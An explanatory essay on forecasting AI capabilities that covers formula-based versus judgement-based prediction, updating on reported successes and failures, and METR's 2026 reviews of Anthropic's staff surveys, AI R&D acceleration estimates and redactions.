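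Large surveys are more useful for comparisons. If managers and engineers overestimate by the same factor, the error cancels when we divide one group's average by the other's. A large sample then makes the ratio more precise. The same is true if the same people answer in two different years, provided their bias hasn't changed.

### Should the forecaster follow the formula?

Many forecasters would rather look at all the evidence and settle on a number that feels right than combine the evidence by a fixed rule. Psychologists call the first approach clinical prediction, because much of the early research compared psychologists' and psychiatrists' judgements with simple formulas. They call the second approach mechanical prediction.

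In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of formulas with professional judgement, and the formulas did at least as well in essentially all of them. In 2000, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than human judgement on average. Mechanical prediction was clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and human judgement was clearly better in 6% to 16%.

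Formulas do well largely because they are consistent. A person may give the same survey much less weight after a frustrating afternoon with a coding agent. A formula also doesn't give extra weight to a vivid story. Practitioners' opinions can still be useful as inputs to the formula. In one early study, a formula clearly beat psychiatric staff even though it relied on the same kind of vague impressions that they used.

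The usual reply is that a formula can't take account of a fact that nobody thought to include. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the formula. In AI forecasting, a comparable fact might be that the test questions leaked into a model's training data, or that everyone in the survey used a faulty version of the model.

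People too often think they have found a broken leg, a fact that justifies overruling the formula. Suppose a formula for yes-or-no questions is right 70% of the time, and a forecaster overrules it on 20 questions. On four of them, the forecaster has found a decisive fact and the formula is wrong. On the other 16, the formula is right at its usual rate, or about 11 times. The forecaster gets about nine of the 20 right, including all four with decisive facts, but would have got about 11 right by following the formula.

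A forecaster can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which facts would justify overruling the formula. It also helps to record both the formula's forecast and the final one each time, and to check later which was closer. If overruling the formula mostly makes the forecasts worse, the forecaster should do it less often.

The argument for formulas is weaker for AI than in many of the studies Grove and colleagues reviewed, where researchers could often work out the weights from hundreds of past cases. Here the forecaster has to guess the bias, the standard deviations and the correlation. Formulas don't always beat human judgement even with plenty of data. In the few studies that compare doctors with formal diagnostic rules, the rules have rarely done better. Still, a forecaster who writes down a correction of 1.49 and a correlation of 0.3 gives other people specific numbers to dispute,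 which makes the forecast much easier to criticise than an overall impression.

### What one success or one failure shows

A single report should sometimes change a forecast a great deal, especially if it describes a verified success at something most people thought AI could not do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a new model can find a certain kind of security flaw. If it can, a skilled user has a 50% chance of getting it to find one in an afternoon. If it can't, there is still a 1% chance that the user will report a success and an expert will mistakenly confirm it. A confirmed success should then raise the forecast from 5% to about 72%.

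A verified success is then 50 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the forecaster's probability from 5% to 72%. A failure is only about twice as likely if the model lacks the ability, so it roughly halves the odds and lowers the probability from 5% to 2.6%. Starting from 50%, a success would raise the probability to 98%, but a failure would lower it only to 34%.

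A single failure is weaker evidence than a single success because it has so many other possible explanations. The user may have given poor instructions, chosen a weak model or stopped too soon. Many failures add little if they share the same explanation, as when ten people all tried the free version of a chatbot. At curl, Joshua Rogers's one list of real bugs was better evidence of what an expert could do with AI tools than all the worthless reports before it.

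How much a reported success should raise the forecaster's estimate depends heavily on how it was verified. If the forecaster has only the user's word, and 20% of people who fail would believe they had succeeded, the report raises the probability from 5% to just 12%. Even if a careful check wrongly passes only 1% of failures, when 1,000 users attempt something impossible, about ten convincing successes will appear online. Someone else should therefore repeat the result, preferably using a different check.

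A reported success shows that a model can do something, but not that it does so reliably. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and 10,000 people try once each, about ten of them will have a real success to post. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly argues that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or how serious its use would be in practice.

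Failures are more informative than successes about an agent's reliability. Suppose a company says that its agent handles 99% of invoices correctly. Ten successes in a row are only weak evidence for this, because an agent that was right only 90% of the time would manage them about 35% of the time. But if the company is right, two or more failures should occur in fewer than one in 200 sets of ten attempts. A buyer who sees this should conclude that the 99% figure is wrong, or at least doesn't apply to the buyer's own invoices.

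### Different weights for different questions

The best weights depend on what the forecaster is predicting. No study has worked them out for each kind of question, so the numbers below are only reasonable starting points.

A forecaster estimating the uplift people get from AI today should give most weight to a recent randomised trial on similar work. If there is no such trial, a corrected survey and a benchmark-based estimate should get roughly similar weight, as in the example above. The survey should get more if it had a random sample and a high response rate, and the benchmark-based estimate should get less if the benchmark's tasks are very different from the work.

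The best evidence of whether a model is fit for a particular job is how well it does on a sample of that job, graded by someone who knows what good work looks like. A forecaster can start from a benchmark result and count it as a small number of the team's own tasks. Suppose a benchmark suggests a 60% success rate and the forecaster counts it as ten tasks, or six successes and four failures. The team then tries 20 tasks of its own and gets nine usable results. The combined estimate is (6 + 9)/(10 + 20) = 50%. The team's own test has two-thirds of the weight in this estimate, and would have 90% after 90 tasks.

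Practitioner reports should get very little weight, perhaps a tenth, in a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. The trend in past scores is a better guide, and forecasters in AI Digest's survey predicted most scores fairly well. Because a percentage can't rise above 100, extending the trend in the odds of success works better than extending the trend in the score. If a score rose from 57% to 80% in a year, the odds tripled from 1.33 to 4. If they triple again, they will reach 12, a score of 92%.

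A user's complaint that the model still fails at hard problems should barely change this forecast, because the score already includes those failures. Meehl's broken-leg exception applies if someone has gone through the unsolved problems and found that the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the benchmark. The forecast should then change a lot, because a model that gives only correct answers could score no more than 90%.

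Distant milestones are the hardest to forecast because small errors in the rate of progress grow over time. Suppose we want to know when AI will complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's benchmark results suggest a time horizon of about 40 hours today, while OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work suggest about three hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours from each starting point if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or if progress slows and it doubles every seven months.

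| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, from the benchmark | 20 months | 40 months |
| 3 hours, from work at OpenAI | 34 months | 66 months |

The two sources inform different parts of the forecast. Evidence from real work helps set the starting point, which moves the forecast date by 14 to 26 months. Repeated benchmark results are the best evidence about the rate of progress, which moves the date by 20 to 32 months. If the horizon in real work also grows more slowly than on benchmarks, as Naam argues, the date could be later than any in the table.

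Many milestones also depend on factors other than AI's capabilities. For example, radiologists and hospital managers know much more than AI researchers about the other factors that determine how many radiologists a hospital needs, so a forecaster should rely mostly on their views for that part of the forecast. But they have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve, and their opinion of today's software should hardly affect a forecast for 2035.

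## What happens when a safety decision rests on staff judgement?

Some AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of capability, so they have to decide whether each new model has reached one. One such level concerns AI research and development (AI R&D). A model that could do its developers' jobs could speed up work on its successors, perhaps so much that safety research could not keep up.

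Benchmarks are useful for this decision as long as models fail them. A model that can't do short research exercises that any junior researcher could manage clearly can't replace the researcher. But a model that passes may or may not be able to do the job, which involves much more than the exercises. Once models pass, the tests can no longer rule out danger, but they don't prove it either. The company still has to decide, and its own staff know the model best.

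Anthropic was close to this point by November 2025. In the post that wunan quoted, Hjalmar Wijk noted that all of the company's AI R&D tests were nearly saturated for Claude Opus 4.5. He thought the company had provided very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research soon.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

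The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. It reasoned that a model that fell short was also far from automating AI research as a whole, which it treated as an early indicator for other fields.

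METR reviewed this argument in March and April, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It graded faults as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical ones, meaning faults that would have made it disagree with the conclusion.

It considered the answer options a significant fault. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is hardly compatible with a very low risk.

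METR also had significant doubts that the staff could answer the question accurately. In its early-2025 trial, experienced developers had misjudged how AI affected work they had just finished. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of predicting what other people could do with a new model after three months of improvements.

The questionnaire's title and wording may have suggested which answer the company hoped for. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the AI Safety Levels it uses to decide how strict its safeguards must be. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling ASL 4 in or out, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought mentioning the survey's purpose was reasonable, and rated the wording a minor fault.

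Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and considered this another minor fault.

Even without pressure, following up with only one side makes the result less reliable. Some of the 11 people who chose "unlikely" may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider. The follow-up could therefore correct only the mistakes that made the model look too capable.

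One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. In its original review, METR described this as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. The accurate result was that 15 people gave the model a chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR left this criticism out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

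METR called the small sample a minor weakness. Five out of 16 is 31%, but even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, the share of all its researchers who would have given such an answer could be between about 14% and 56%. The 16 also estimated how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, according to the LessWrong version of Redwood Research's post.

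The argument's other problem, which even a perfect survey would not have fixed, is that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the research direction. Staff could then truthfully say that the model can't do a researcher's whole job, even though the company is developing new models much faster.

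### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. Evidence from elsewhere led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, which included a time-horizon estimate and early results on MirrorCode, indicated that the model could not do R&D on its own in the key fields. The model had also been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

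In answer to METR's questions, Anthropic also described how staff used the model, shared results from the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made. METR said these answers were meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough without the outside evidence. Examples of mistakes also come from staff, but outsiders can judge whether a competent researcher would make those mistakes.

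Most of the outside evidence came after the release. Months of uneventful public use can show that a decision was right, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no public use to learn from. METR's agreement is therefore little reason to trust the next survey of this kind, especially for a more capable model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

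In its next Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in that rating, partly because its best task-based tests had now saturated.

By then the main question had changed from whether AI could replace a researcher to how much it was speeding up research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has had a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" since July. The threshold requires that the overall capabilities of Anthropic's models be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing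 power or other inputs.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's public position that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version's central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

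From the private figures for one leading indicator, METR worked out a speedup of 1.97. In its view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was probably true as a best guess, but it made Anthropic seem more clearly below its threshold than its evidence showed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

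### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The review was part of a much larger investigation. In April, Redwood Research had suggested that a third party survey or interview Anthropic's staff about how much AI was helping them. METR did this and more from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results.

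METR looked at benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. For these models, it had to rely on the company's figures and the impressions of people who had used them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates.

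| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions mostly fit the data about as well but gave estimates as low as 1.1, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

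METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor comparison.

The estimate also depends on the period METR used as a baseline. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20% faster than METR measured, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

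Judging by the public models alone, Anthropic could have made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. These models appear in METR's trend even if Anthropic never sold them, because METR dated models by when most employees could use them.

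Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, because those are what the benchmarks contain. The speedup on open-ended work is much less certain.

### How much the staff's answers mattered

Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. Based on records, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Separating the effects of AI, new staff and better ideas is harder, and for that METR needed people who could describe how the work had changed.

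The interviews showed no consensus among staff on how much of the speedup was due to AI. Brinsa recounts that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Much of the reasoning behind it is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews influenced it.

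Staff opinion had much less influence on the estimate of the pace itself. In October, employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR considered this very loose evidence. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer, and later voters could see how their colleagues had voted.

Still, 12x may be more plausible than it sounds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for the pace of progress to double. Like Greenblatt in his critique of the earlier 4x survey, she counts both better algorithms and larger training runs as sources of progress. If training runs grow no faster than before, the pace of algorithmic progress has to more than double, perhaps increasing by a factor of 2.5 to 3. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to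 allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup.

If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and computing power does not change, research speed grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make research two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour.

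Cotra's result is close to the staff's 12x, but it supports the polls only weakly, because she says that substantially more or less than 10x is also plausible. An average answer of 5x or 20x could have seemed to fit as well. Greenblatt's formula, which doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, implies that researchers need to work only 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. If they worked 12 times as fast, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast, which is just above METR's 95% interval for the main benchmark analysis.

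Staff may have overestimated how much AI sped them up, as the developers in METR's 2025 study did, or they may have been thinking only of the work they do with AI. METR's benchmark figures don't show which explanation is right.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

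This concern is reasonable, but a company could also use it to avoid criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much each redaction protects. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The remaining evidence is mostly inconclusive by itself. METR wrote that many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is still an improvement on the February survey, because METR is outside the company, could question the staff and compared their answers with records.

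METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

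Anthropic also had some control over what METR could investigate. It could decline requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This shows that a company can limit an outside assessment before there is a report to redact. It doesn't show that the answer would have been embarrassing, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

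### Questionnaires before a release

An eleven-week investigation takes too long to repeat for every new model, so METR also does shorter evaluations before release. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026), relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the factors that affect control over it, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks its AI R&D.

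METR compared this with what it knew about earlier models and the general trend. It also had ten business days to test the model and could read the model's reasoning. It used a few tasks, including an open-ended research project with a written report and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

A written questionnaire is more useful than a general poll because the company must commit to specific answers, which METR can compare with its own tests and with what happens after the release. But the answers come from a company that wants to release the model, and a single interview doesn't show how much its researchers disagree.

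METR's work for Anthropic in 2026 varied a lot in access and in how much control Anthropic had over the published text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fourth case in the table, assesses a different part of the August report.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
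| Review of the February report's R&D section | Report, survey questions, written answers | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, a few tests by METR | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October | Internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
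| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration, November | Internal data, staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Could redact; METR could say where this affected its findings |

Anthropic redacted material only in the case where METR had the most access. Reviewers with less access have fewer secrets to reveal, so a text without redactions is not necessarily based on better evidence. The right to veto is more worrying, because if a company can block a critical review, readers see only the reviews it allowed. METR has said that it wants to limit companies to redactions.

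### Why tests may not replace staff judgement

New benchmarks could in principle let companies rely less on their staff's opinions. But in METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities that matter for AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

One reason is that testing a model with a time horizon of about 40 hours requires many tasks that take skilled people a week or more. Having three people do each of 20 such tasks would take 2,400 hours. At the $50 to $150 an hour that METR has paid developers in its trials, that would cost $120,000 to $360,000. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the same number of suitably long tasks would cost about ten times as much a year later.

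METR can save money by estimating how hard a task is instead of timing people on it, but the benchmark then depends partly on expert judgement. Grading also depends on judgement, because the most relevant research tasks have no answer that a program can check. When METR had models design new tests of AI for the update, its own researchers had to decide whether the designs were good. Better benchmarks may therefore still rely on staff judgement, though on narrower questions than whether a model can replace a researcher.

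The update also covers only public models. AI companies' most capable models are often unreleased, so outsiders cannot run or measure them.

### What insiders know and what they want

The best argument for asking insiders is that only they have used the unreleased models. They also know what else changed at the company, such as a wave of hiring or a new source of data. Someone looking only at public scores could easily mistake the effects of those changes for the effect of AI.

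Outsiders have sometimes been too sceptical. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. Anthropic's estimates, about 1.7 times in one system card and at least 1.5 times in another, were closer to METR's eventual figure of 1.9. However, METR used much of the same data, so the two companies' figures are not fully independent.

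However, insiders have an interest in the answer, which can favour either a low or a high estimate of a model's capability. Judging that a model hasn't crossed a safety threshold lets the company avoid delays and extra safeguards, while judging it to be very useful helps sales and could raise the value of any shares employees own. This matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. In its filing, it said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already met it.

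Some of the enthusiasm is probably sincere, since people who chose to work on a technology tend to believe in it. One reader of Redwood Research's post pointed out that very smart employees of AI companies have long reported that their next model feels like a major change.

We should therefore give more weight to an insider's statement if it goes against the company's interest in that decision. Anthropic's private admission that it might already have exceeded a factor of 2 is more convincing than its public statement that it had not. The researcher who credited hiring made the company's product look less impressive, but that answer was also convenient for a company close to a threshold that counts only acceleration due to AI.

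Forecasts are another way to test insiders' judgement. Anthropic gave METR its predictions of how a future model would score on internal measures. Once that model exists, METR could compare the predictions with the results to see how well Anthropic's staff understand their own progress. Anthropic redacted the details of its forecasts, so for now nobody else can make that comparison.
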